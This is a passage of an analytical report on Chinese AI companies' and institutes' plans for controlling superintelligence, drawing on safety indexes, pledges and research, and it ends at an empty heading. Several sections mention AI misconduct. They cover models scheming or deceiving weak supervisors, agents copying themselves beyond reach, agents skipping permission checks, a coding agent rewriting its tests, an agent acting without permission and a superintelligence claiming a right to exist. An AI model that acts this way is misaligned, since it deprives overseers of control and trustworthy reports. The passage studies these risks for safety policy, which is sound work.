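Some observers think Chinese developers believe in AGI at most and regard superintelligence as an American preoccupation. Afra goes further and describes a "faith gap" in China, where technologists constantly talk about AGI without believing in it. The Mint report, from September 2026, found engineers at leading Chinese developers who consider an existential threat distant because the technology is still immature and their models trail American ones. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab offered a related explanation, that people at American companies may see more dangerous things because they work on stronger systems.

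Kyle Chan gives the fullest version of the argument in *China is scared of AI* (2026). He argues that American companies focus on recursive self-improvement and believe that a takeoff, the point at which the feedback loop escapes human control, may be close. Chinese companies also work on self-improvement, but they have far fewer chips and progress more slowly, so they think a takeoff is a long way off, and a company with this view will try to catch up first. Chan adds that founders of Chinese AI companies do not issue warnings like Sam Altman's in 2015, before he headed OpenAI, that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

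Some Chinese researchers say much the same about the technology itself. In 凤凰网's *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* (2026), Qu Ao, formerly of ByteDance's Seed research team, calls recursive self-improvement a gimmick for now. He says agents can read code, change it, run it and try again, but these are only partial loops. Even Tang's letter supports Chan on one point, since he writes that getting from AGI to superintelligence will take enormous computing power as well as better algorithms.

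All of this concerns timing. Chan does not deny that Chinese companies are working on self-improvement, and Tang is spending most of a $5 billion fundraising on the full version and the models it will train, despite being "far" from it. "AGI but not superintelligence" is a wrong description of what Alibaba and Z.ai are trying to build, though it fits Yao's stated goal at Tencent better.

The believers are executives, who may exaggerate to promote their companies' shares, while the sceptics include unnamed engineers and outside analysts, who have little reason to. But executives decide what a company trains, so an engineer's doubts about superintelligence won't stop a project that the chief executive has funded.

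The argument that a chip shortage will prevent superintelligence may also weaken. Wu wants Alibaba Cloud's data centres to exceed 20 gigawatts by 2032, and Alibaba says up to 500,000 of its next AI chips will work together in one cluster. Meeting those targets would be hard, but a company that expects to meet them can't also count on the shortage being permanent.

### Why the aim makes the question fair

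Wu could reasonably leave an alignment plan out of his keynote, since he was addressing developers and investors, and American executives also give cheerful speeches. But Alibaba should have a plan somewhere, because it has told the public what it intends to build, and people outside the company would share the consequences of losing control of it.

In his 2025 speech, Wu forecast his data centres' energy use seven years ahead and presented the spending as preparation for the era of superintelligence. If his company can plan its electricity use for a technology it hasn't invented, it can also write down which result would make it stop and check, and it needs to do so even if the danger is distant.

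Alibaba could state, for example, how many cycles a model may run on itself before a person must approve the next. Z.ai could publish its definition of a high-risk change and say who reviews such changes. Both companies already run loops that these rules would cover. If Chan is right about the takeoff, they have time to test the rules while the models are still weak enough for people to catch their mistakes.

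## What Chinese companies have published and promised about control

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have promised to manage the risks of their models. As of 3 June 2026, none had published a safety framework or a plan for aligning superintelligence. Z.ai says it has a strategy for keeping AGI under control but keeps it internal. The fullest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which compares the three with six Western companies.

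### How three Chinese developers scored

The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, and seven outside experts graded it. One of the experts was Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. In April 2026, the staff also sent each company a 35-question survey. Z.ai answered, but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not.

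The institute did not grade Moonshot, MiniMax, Tencent or ByteDance. It nearly left out DeepSeek, which had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition because of the company's "sustained investment toward superintelligence-level research".

| Area | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (top scorer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
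| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |
| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ |

In existential safety, which covers alignment and control, the institute found no public strategy at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, the division of Alibaba it grades. It also found that none of the three Chinese companies had published a plan for monitoring and controlling the models their own staff use. Two Western companies, xAI and Mistral, scored below Z.ai and Alibaba overall, and Mistral came last.

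The D- that Z.ai and Alibaba received for safety frameworks seems generous, since neither company has such a framework. Reviewers gave both a little credit for signing an industry pledge, which one reviewer called "generic", and for having dedicated safety teams.

All three Chinese companies scored lower than in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition. On a scale up to 4.3, Z.ai fell from 1.12 to 0.88, Alibaba from 0.98 to 0.87 and DeepSeek from 1.02 to 0.47. This is weak evidence that their practices got worse, because the institute had replaced some of its reviewers and added indicators on safety incidents and military work. A company that publishes nothing new while its models become more capable may also look worse to the same reviewer.

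DeepSeek has said the least of the three, which may not be entirely its own choice. The Future of Life Institute cites a 2025 Reuters report that Beijing had told the company not to speak to the media without approval. DeepSeek researcher Chen Deli told a state-backed conference that AI would eventually free people from work entirely and would "shake society to its core". His warning concerns jobs rather than control, since an AI system could put everyone out of work while doing exactly what its developer intended.

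### Z.ai's unpublished strategy

In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk, and called this one of several promising signs from the lower-scoring companies. It urged every developer to either present a credible plan for controlling AGI and superintelligence or make clear that it did not intend to build them.

Z.ai gave a different answer in 2026, choosing "Yes, internally" when the Future of Life Institute asked about its plan for AGI in a survey. Another option, "No, but we're working on it", would have matched the December report.

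The survey asked companies that chose this option why they had not published their plan. Z.ai replied that the field was developing rapidly and that there were "still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions". Z.ai might need to revise its plan because of that uncertainty, but this is a poor reason to keep the plan secret. OpenAI published its superalignment approach in 2023 despite similar uncertainty, so outsiders could see where it fell short. A risk that publication would help attackers would be a better reason for secrecy, but Z.ai did not give it.

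Outsiders can't tell whether the strategy is a detailed protocol or two pages of principles. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies report and has to assume their official statements are truthful.

Z.ai answered the survey before Tang Jie announced the "Touch High" plan in July and before the company raised money for its self-training system in September. A strategy written for earlier models may not cover a system that rewrites its own code. Z.ai could clear this up by publishing only the part on self-training, if there is one.

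Z.ai's leaders have also taken public positions that are hard to reconcile. In October 2025 its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. No other leader of the nine companies in the index signed, although six employees of Anthropic, five of Google DeepMind and four of OpenAI did. Nine months later, Tang told Z.ai's staff that the path to superintelligence was irreversible and that the company would pursue it.

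Zhang may want a ban that binds everyone while seeing no point in Z.ai stopping alone. That position would be coherent, and it resembles that of Anthropic and OpenAI, which say they would support a pause only if other leading developers stopped at the same time. But a chief executive's signature on an open letter doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Z.ai could show that the signature reflects company policy by stating what evidence of controllability it would require before going further.

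### Safety work inside the companies

According to Z.ai's survey answers, its Safety Center has more than ten technical staff working on what the company calls immediate product safety. They try to prevent jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) and build classifiers that detect harmful content. This work is useful, but it deals with misuse of current models and contributes little to aligning a system that its developers can't supervise.

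Z.ai also reported that it was well prepared for emergencies. The Future of Life Institute listed five capabilities, and Z.ai selected all of them:

- It can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and has tested this.
- It can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off a capability such as web browsing, and has tested this too.
- It has held a full live drill in the past 12 months.
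- It has a written plan with a named incident commander and staff on duty around the clock.
- It has 24-hour contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats.

If these answers are accurate, Z.ai has some of what a plan needs, including a named person who takes charge in an emergency. But selecting an option on a form is weaker evidence than showing that the procedure works. OpenAI cited a real case in which it withdrew a GPT-4o update after finding that it made the model excessively flattering. Z.ai can also roll back only the copies it runs itself, not those that people have downloaded.

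Z.ai's monitoring of how its staff use its models is more relevant to superintelligence. The company says it logs all inputs and outputs from internal use, keeps them for at least 30 days, and analyses them for abnormal activity, including harmful use and "unexpected attempts by AI". It also monitors outputs live and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious ones. A developer would need this kind of control over a model that helps to build its successor, because such a model can do damage before its release.

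However, Z.ai says it manages risk less strictly for internal use than for public release. The looser rules apply to four risks: cyberattacks, AI research and development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) and scheming (secretly pursuing aims of its own). If a system trains itself, the rules should probably be stricter for internal use, because the training happens inside the company. Being stricter with the public version can make sense for a chatbot, since far more people can misuse it.

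Another test is task-specific fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a copy of its model to excel at something dangerous, to see how dangerous the model could become. Z.ai said it had done this in at most two high-risk areas before releasing its latest model, and the only area it selected was "deceptive alignment / autonomy". A deceptively aligned model behaves well to protect aims that its developers would reject.

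The choice is surprising because Z.ai passed over biological, chemical and cyber risks, which are more immediate for a company that lets anyone download and fine-tune its models. OpenAI did no such fine-tuning for GPT-5.5, arguing that testing versions without the usual refusals was enough for a model whose weights it keeps private. It did fine-tune its open-weight model, gpt-oss, for biological and cyber tasks, and published the results. Z.ai's test addresses a question that matters more for superintelligence, but the survey doesn't report its results.

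Z.ai also endorsed two principles about the intermediate steps that many models write out before answering, which people or other models can read for signs of trouble. The first is that developers should keep this reasoning understandable to humans. The second is that they should be careful about training a model to remove undesirable reasoning, since the model may learn to hide it instead. OpenAI endorsed only the second. Neither company selected a third principle, that developers should disclose what pressure their training puts on a model's reasoning. Outsiders need that disclosure to check whether a company follows the other two.

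There is less evidence about Alibaba, which did not answer the survey. The institute describes two layers of safety work, one in the Qwen team that builds the models and one in Alibaba's security team. Reviewers credited the company with disclosing more than its peers about its models' propensity for misalignment. Such disclosures help outsiders judge whether a model tends to pursue the wrong aims, which refusal scores don't measure.

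Reviewers also noted an incident at Alibaba involving "agentic behaviors without permission", and judged that the company had addressed it properly. An agent that acts without permission is a small case of what people fear from a superintelligence, and it is encouraging that Alibaba could correct it. But Alibaba's engineers could still understand and stop that system. Alibaba's month-long self-improvement run with Qwen3.8-Max is a harder test of the same controls.

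### Four papers from Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute counted four pieces of relevant safety research from Alibaba since 2023: one in 2024, two in 2025 and one in the first five months of 2026. It counted none from DeepSeek or Z.ai, and 46 from Anthropic, 20 of them from 2025.

The institute counts research that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse, including interpretability, methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to judge, tests for dangerous capabilities, and experiments with models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. It excludes research on making models more capable, papers on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), and model cards, which developers publish to describe a model and its tests.

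Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compiled the original list, which covered the period up to July 2025. The institute's staff extended it through May 2026 and added their own research on five companies, including the three Chinese ones. They may have missed something, particularly in Chinese.

Excluding model cards could understate the safety work of a company that reports it only alongside its models. The institute credits Z.ai with some safety research "built into products" but counts no papers from it. However, Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long model cards that don't count, so the exclusion can't explain much of the difference between 46 and zero.

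DeepSeek's small size partly explains why it published no papers. It has one-twentieth of Anthropic's staff, so at Anthropic's rate per employee it would have published two or three, and the difference between two papers and none is small. Size doesn't excuse Alibaba's result, because the company has a large AI budget.

Companies can also use methods that others have published, so DeepSeek's count of zero does not prove that its models are badly aligned. Research papers matter more for superintelligence, because aligning it requires methods that nobody has worked out yet. If a company expects to build superintelligence but publishes none of this work, outsiders have little reason to believe it is developing those methods.

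### The Seoul commitments and the Chinese pledge

Chinese companies have signed two main sets of safety promises. The first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, came from the AI summit that Britain and South Korea held in Seoul in May 2024. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign there. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and Singer cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

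Each company promised at Seoul to produce a safety framework. The framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it enough, and say what the company will do if a model reaches them. The company must also explain how outsiders, such as governments and academics, help assess its models, and share with trusted bodies the details it can't make public.

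The second set is Chinese. The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) appeared that December with 17 signatories. The alliance is a consortium that works under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its members made six commitments:

1. Appoint a leader and a team for AI safety, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risk throughout development and deployment.
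2. Have specialists attack each model to find its weaknesses before releasing or updating it.
3. Protect training data, business secrets and users' privacy.
4. Secure the hardware and software that AI systems run on.
5. Tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
6. Research the safety of frontier applications and share the findings.

The sixth commitment comes closest to addressing loss of control. It commits companies to studying "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied intelligence, meaning AI that acts through a robot or another physical body. But it lists these elements alongside bias and discrimination, and requires companies only to assess them. A company that found its agents uncontrollable could still release them without breaking the commitment.

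Singer finds that the two pledges share much of their content, and sometimes the same wording, but differ on red lines. Companies that signed at Seoul must say which risks are unacceptable and what happens when a model reaches them. The Chinese pledge is more detailed on data, infrastructure and open-source models. Its baselines might serve as thresholds, but it sets no consequence for crossing them. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

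The Chinese pledge may matter more than its wording suggests. Singer points out that working groups from the same alliance made recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that remember this may treat the commitments as an early draft of regulation. If the government turned the 2024 text into law, Chinese developers would have to test their models and appoint someone responsible for safety, but they wouldn't need a method for aligning superintelligence or a rule for when to stop. The Seoul commitments don't require an alignment method either, though they do require thresholds.

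### Who signed and who has complied

DeepSeek's position has caused some confusion, partly because one English version of the Chinese pledge translates its name as "DeepQuest". That version lists MiniMax under its company name, Xiyu, and ByteDance under its cloud business, Volcano Engine.

| Company | Signed at Seoul, May 2024 | Among the first to sign the Chinese pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
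| Z.ai | Yes | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes |
| Alibaba | No | Yes |
| Tencent | No | Yes |
| ByteDance | No | Yes |
| MiniMax | No | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | No | No |

An expanded version of the Chinese commitments appeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. It has a seventh commitment, to take part in international dialogue on AI safety and to educate the public. It also asks companies to prevent the abuse of frontier AI in high-risk settings. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the changes as slight and reports that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round.

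The Future of Life Institute lists the July 2025 version under DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which seems to contradict that report, but its accompanying note dates the three companies' signatures to 2024. Both accounts can be true if DeepSeek signed the original and did not sign again. Not signing again would not prove that DeepSeek withdrew its earlier promise, and the alliance may have intended the later text as a programme of further work rather than a new pledge. The evidence therefore indicates that DeepSeek signed the 2024 commitments, but does not establish whether it endorsed or rejected the revision.

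Compliance with the Seoul commitments is easier to check because they require signatories to publish a safety framework. In 2026, two years after promising one, Z.ai told the institute that it had published no official framework. AI Frontiers had already found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance elsewhere was patchy.

Companies that published frameworks have sometimes weakened them. Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its framework that it "would put on hold" development or deployment in certain circumstances. In the second version, it wrote only that its response "may involve" doing so, and it dropped the commitment from the third. Z.ai has never published such a rule.

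The Chinese pledge is harder to check because a company can fulfill most of it without publishing evidence. Z.ai and Alibaba have safety teams, as the first commitment requires. On testing, the three companies' F grades for risk assessment reflect how little they disclosed, so they may have tested more than outsiders can see. On transparency, Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of how they want their models to behave, but the three Chinese companies and Google DeepMind have not. The pledge doesn't specifically ask for such a document, but it would help outsiders decide whether a model's strange action is a failure of alignment or what the developer wanted.

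The public record is weakest on the commitment to share frontier research. The institute counted four papers from Alibaba and none from DeepSeek or Z.ai, though the pledge also covers research outside that count, including work on bias. The pledge sets no minimum or deadline and names nobody to check whether companies comply.

### Chinese-language documents and regulatory filings

Chinese industry insiders object to this kind of comparison, arguing in The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) that Chinese companies reduce AI risks in their own way and should not be judged by Western standards. A foreign institute could miss documents in Chinese, and a company might focus on satisfying a regulator instead of publishing a framework.

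The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese laws, standards and policy documents in each area, and it used some Chinese-language sources. It also accepts that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary promises partly because they deal with regulators in other ways. It could still have missed something, but in the survey, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek could each have named a published framework in any language. Z.ai replied that it had none, and the other two did not name one.

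Part of the difference also comes from law. Western developers published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, and Illinois has passed a law requiring annual independent audits. Because the law increasingly requires such documents, Western companies do not deserve full credit for them, and Chinese companies should not be blamed as if they had ignored a similar requirement.

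Chinese law places other heavy demands on AI companies. They had registered 302 chatbots, image generators and similar systems with the government by the end of 2024, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The process resembles licensing, and the institute puts the maximum fines for breaking the underlying rules at 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. Breaking a voluntary pledge can cost a Western company much less.

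But the registration process tests for content, discrimination and other domestic concerns. As of June 2026, the institute found no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly addressed the risks of frontier AI. DeepSeek helped draft the national standard on basic security requirements for generative AI, but that standard doesn't mention frontier risks either. A complete filing could therefore contain nothing about controlling a superhuman system.

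Incident reporting rules differ in focus in the same way. Chinese providers must remove unlawful content, adjust the model where necessary and report the matter to the authorities. California requires a report within 15 days if a loss of control causes death or injury, or if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The Chinese rule might not require a report if an agent secretly disabled its own monitoring.

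The objection is strongest on testing, because people outside these companies also test their models. In July 2025 a state think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), released safety evaluations of 15 models: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated one a "controllable risk", three low risk and nine medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The F grades for risk assessment may therefore understate how much testing takes place in China.

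Yet CAICT's tests have also found high risks, and ChinAI notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. Customers and foreign governments don't know which company's model failed, though Chinese officials may. Naming the models would let outsiders check whether each developer fixed the problem before its next release.

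## What Chinese institutes and universities propose

The most explicit Chinese writing on superintelligence comes from researchers at state-backed institutes and universities rather than at commercial developers. They have asked what a superintelligent system might come to value, how to make a model's safety keep pace with its abilities, and which results should delay a release. Among the companies, Z.ai has come closest to adopting their work.

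### Super co-alignment

The proposal that deals most directly with superintelligence comes from a group led by Yi Zeng of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team took on, which is that people can't give useful feedback to a system far more intelligent than they are. Zeng and his colleagues think weak-to-strong training, one popular answer, has fundamental flaws.

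In weak-to-strong training, a weaker model supervises a stronger one to simulate people supervising a superintelligence. Researchers had a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervise the much stronger GPT-4, and recovered much of GPT-4's ability. This is encouraging if a strong model can already do a task and needs only a rough indication of what its supervisor wants.

Zeng and colleagues object that a strong model could deceive a supervisor too weak to notice. They also doubt that the result would hold for a real superintelligence, which might resist its training and would have no clear reason to keep learning from a weaker supervisor. They dislike that values pass only from people to the machine. They expect a superintelligence to ask for privacy, dignity and a right to exist, and they think people will have to change their own values too.

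Their alternative combines oversight from outside with motives built into the system. The outside part would run as a loop:

1. Automated tests examine a model's values from several angles and search for cases where it departs from what people want.
2. Interpretability tools trace each departure to its cause.
3. The developer corrects that cause, which should work better than retraining the model blindly.
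4. People update the standards as society and AI change, with different safeguards for each stage of AI's development.

People keep the final decision, and some limits, such as human safety, stay fixed.

The built-in part is for situations that no rule covers. Zeng and colleagues think a model that has learned only dos and don'ts doesn't understand what they are for. They would first give it a sense of self, including an awareness that its actions affect others. They would then develop theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, and empathy, so that the system cares about other people's interests as it does its own. They expect moral reasoning to grow out of these abilities, as they think it did in mammals, whose care for their young gradually extended to kin and groups. They say all this has to happen while people can still control AI, and they compare it to teaching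 a child.

Suppose a superintelligent system runs a power grid and can prevent a general blackout by cutting power to one district. Outside oversight might supply a rule against cutting power to hospitals. Built-in empathy should make the system also consider people on ventilators at home, whom the rule's writers forgot.

Zeng and colleagues want both parts because each can go wrong alone. A system that understands people well can be better at both helping and deceiving them, so somebody has to watch it. A system acting on its own idea of justice may also choose differently from people in a moral dilemma.

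People would make the final decision about a system whose reasoning they can't follow, which is the problem the proposal began with. Letting both human and AI values evolve makes this problem harder, because a persuasive superintelligence could talk people into accepting its values, and the two would then count as aligned. A recognised right to exist could also make a faulty system harder to shut down. Zeng and colleagues admit that nothing guarantees a harmonious outcome.

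The evidence for built-in empathy is also at an early stage. Members of the group have built agents that imagine themselves in another's position, and they report that the agents put others first when interests conflict. But an agent that had only learned what the test rewards would behave the same way in it as one that cared about others.

External testing is closer to current practice. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for evaluating frontier risks. Zeng is a co-author, and several of the others work at the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment.

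### University work on weak supervisors

Some technical research supports Zeng's doubts about weak supervisors. *AI Safety in China #17*, a newsletter from the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI, lists work on "weak-to-strong deception" among recent Chinese safety papers. The worry is that a strong model behaves well on questions its supervisor can judge and badly on the rest. For example, if a supervisor understood arithmetic but not law, the model could score well by getting every sum in a contract right while inserting a harmful clause.

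Zeng and colleagues cite this research as evidence that weak evaluators may be unable to detect deception. An experiment on existing models can demonstrate the mechanism but not measure how often a superintelligence would use it.

A Peking University group proposed Aligner, a method in which a small model learns the difference between flawed answers and better ones, then corrects a larger model's answers. Repeating the correction can improve the large model step by step, and the small model can work with many different large ones. The method depends on correcting an answer being easier than producing one. That is often true for a wrong sum or an invented citation, but it may not be for an economic plan whose flaw takes ten years to appear.

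### The AI-45° Law and SafeWork-R1

The Center for Safe & Trustworthy AI at Shanghai AI Laboratory (Shanghai AI Lab) proposed a simpler principle in *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), that developers should balance safety and capability. On a graph with capability along the bottom and safety up the side, a model that gains equally in both moves along a 45-degree diagonal. Under the version in *R²AI* (2025), brief departures from the line are tolerable, but staying below it raises the risk of catastrophic misalignment. Rising above it may slow innovation unnecessarily.

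This "law" is a target that developers are not forced to meet. The 2024 paper also describes five levels of trustworthy AGI: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. A driverless car that reliably recognises pedestrians is trustworthy in perception, but that does not mean it can be trusted to choose its own goals.

In July 2025 the lab presented a model that it said came closer to the line. In Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the researchers start with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an Alibaba model that handles text and images. They train it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each and adjusts to score higher. Three other models, called verifiers, help to supply the scores:

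- The safety verifier learned from answers that people had sorted into six categories, including unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals.
- The value verifier learned from about 80,000 examples covering more than 70 kinds of value-related situation. It judges whether an answer is good or bad.
- The knowledge verifier penalises guesses, including lucky ones that turn out to be correct.

The training has four stages:

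1. The model studies long worked examples, so that it learns to reason step by step.
2. Reinforcement learning improves its general abilities, and then trains safety, values and general abilities together. The researchers chose this order because models tended to forget safety when they trained on harder tasks afterwards.
3. More reinforcement learning encourages shorter reasoning. The researchers had noticed that reasoning models often write out sensitive material while thinking, even when the final answer is safe.
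4. The model learns to search for outside information and to state how confident it is.

Stage four contains a small piece of mathematics that resembles an enforced version of the 45° principle. The developer wants accurate answers but also wants reliability, U, to stay above a floor of 0.9. A weight, λ, determines how much reliability counts in training, and after each step the algorithm updates it:

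λ(new) = λ(old) × exp(β × (0.9 − U))

Here β sets the size of the adjustment. If U falls to 0.8, the exponent is positive and λ grows, so the next step puts more weight on reliability, while λ shrinks if U rises above 0.9. A developer could in principle treat other safety properties the same way if it could measure them.

SafeWork-R1 improved on the original Qwen model by an average of 46.54% on safety benchmarks and 13.45% on seven general ones. It scored 92.0% on MM-SafetyBench, 90.5% on SIUO, 74.8% on MSSBench and 65.3% on FLAMES. The lab reports that it outperformed GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which were leading models at the time. In one MSSBench example, a user asks how to keep balance on a snowboard and attaches a picture of someone doing a trick in a city. The model gives advice but also warns about urban snowboarding.

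These results are good evidence that safety training doesn't have to make a model less capable. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence, because people can check whether a model has noticed a hazard in a user's question. The safety verifier learned from human labels and still misjudged about one in seven answers on the lab's own test set. Rewarding shorter reasoning could also leave overseers with less reasoning to read.

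The AI-45° Law also needs fixed scales for safety and capability before it can trigger a pause. SafeWork-R1's safety scores rose about three and a half times as much as its general scores. Taken literally, this puts its progress far above the diagonal, where innovation supposedly suffers. With harder safety tests, the same model might fall below it.

### Red lines, yellow lines and three zones

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI provided clearer decision points in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025. A red line is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning that a developer needs stronger safeguards. The result of an assessment puts a model in one of three zones:

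| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Deploy with standard measures |
| Yellow | Add safeguards and require authorisation |
| Red | Take extraordinary measures, such as restricting deployment or development |

Assessors classify a model by jointly considering its deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that makes harm possible. They could apply this method to self-replication, for example, which is one of the risks the lab tests for.

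An early warning might be a model that copies itself to a second machine during a test. The unacceptable outcome might be copies spreading where nobody can switch them off. Assessors would first look at the environment, since an agent with internet access and a company's cloud password is more dangerous than one in a sealed sandbox. The threat could come from a user who orders the copying or from a misaligned model that does it unprompted. To judge capability, assessors would check whether the model can find its own weights, obtain a server and start the copy. If the model always fails at one of these steps, they should watch that step closely in the next version.

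If the model fell in the yellow zone, the developer might take away the password, log every connection and require a named manager to approve wider use. It would then repeat the assessment until the risk was acceptable.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies the lab's framework to seven risks. No model crossed a red line. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and for strategic deception and scheming, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

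In February 2026, Shanghai AI Lab updated its tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which covers five risks and adds more complex cyber scenarios. It also examines "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they expand their own memories and sets of tools. For example, an agent might remember that skipping a permission check once saved time, and start skipping it everywhere. Something similar could go wrong in the self-improvement loops at Alibaba and Z.ai. The lab also tested ways to reduce the risks.

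The two organisations released version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. Its red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control.

Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. In May 2026, Concordia reported in *AI Safety in China* that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. By August, the platform's risk indices had risen severalfold, and several models had crossed a key threshold. On this evidence, safety against loss of control, the area that matters most for superintelligence, was falling below the 45° line.

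### A Tencent researcher's case against alignment

Some Chinese researchers reject the premise of this work. Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, calls value alignment a "pseudo-concept" in a 2026 essay that Zilan Qian published in English translation. Wang had defended value alignment two years earlier.

Wang argues that values such as liberty, equality and security conflict and can't be measured on a common scale, so no engineer can turn them into a single target. Wang also objects that a few American companies write rules for AI in humanity's name, though humanity has appointed nobody to speak for it, and calls this "value ghostwriting". Wang's third argument is that AI is changing people's values while it learns them. Zeng's group also says that people and AI influence each other, but concludes that they should align with each other, whereas Wang wants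 to drop the concept of alignment.

Wang thinks much alignment work is "alignment theatre", which calms public anxiety without making AI safe. Wang would replace it with open deliberation among everyone affected. Companies would disclose who drafted their models' values and how much money and computing power they spend on alignment. Researchers outside engineering would study how AI changes people. Wang would also remove the words "AGI" and "superintelligence" from public debate, so that the debate could return to problems people can observe now.

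Wang is right that a company can't settle what all of humanity values. But developers could lose control of a system even if everyone agreed on values. For example, when a coding agent rewrites its tests instead of repairing the program, the user knows what the agent should have done. People could decide through deliberation what to ask of a superintelligence, but engineers would still have to make it comply.

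Some of Wang's figures are also hard to check. For example, the essay says that alignment training reduces performance by 8.3% to 14.7% and cites a paper from Stanford and MIT, but doesn't give its title. Qian thinks the criticism of alignment researchers is too harsh and suspects that the complaint about cost reflects China's shortage of money and computing power. The essay is one researcher's opinion and doesn't establish Tencent's policy. Still, an audited alignment budget would be an improvement at any company.

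### Scientists' statements and a national association

Senior Chinese scientists have been more willing than most company founders to talk about losing control of AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the July 2025 World AI Conference reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control. Alongside the conference, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed the Shanghai Consensus, which called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design.

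The Shanghai Consensus calls for limits on AI development, while the open letter that Z.ai's chief executive signed that October calls for a conditional ban on superintelligence. A scientist who signed the first does not necessarily support the second, because someone could support these red lines and still want to build superintelligence. The Consensus is good evidence that concern about controlling AI extends beyond the West. But its signatories can't make a company stop training, so its effect depends on governments and developers.

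China also has an organization that could take these ideas abroad, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading institutions launched it at the French AI summit in February 2025, and Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. It brings together prominent experts, but according to AI Frontiers, they face obstacles in turning their ambition into influence.

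One practical obstacle is resources. According to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, the association began as a network of people who already worked at Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, CAICT and elsewhere, without its own budget or staff. Such a network can host meetings and give foreign institutes a contact, but testing every major Chinese model before release would take a permanent team with its own computers.

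### How the proposals compare with a plan

Measured against the checklist for an alignment plan, the proposals have different gaps.

| | Super co-alignment | AI-45° Law and SafeWork-R1 | Frontier AI Risk Management Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A direction for research on superintelligence | Detailed, but for models people can judge | Risk assessment and safeguards |
| Trigger | None | None, since the scales are not fixed | Yellow and red lines |
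| Responsible person | "Humans" decide | None | Committees and review boards, for each developer to set up |
| Resources | None stated | None promised for future work | None stated |
| Outside check | Not specified | Published method and results | Third-party audits for some open-weight models |

Zeng's proposal is a research agenda, and SafeWork-R1 is an experiment with a detailed method. The risk framework is the closest of the three to a plan because it links test results to decisions. A developer could use SafeWork-R1's training as part of its response when a model crosses one of the framework's yellow lines, but it would still lack a tested way to align a system whose work nobody can judge.

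An institute can't fill in the rest of the list for a company, because only the company can name the manager who will stop its training run or set aside its chips. But Shanghai AI Lab also trains the InternLM models, so it could fill in the list for itself. If it published the zone and the responsible person for each InternLM release, companies would have an example to copy.

### What companies have taken up

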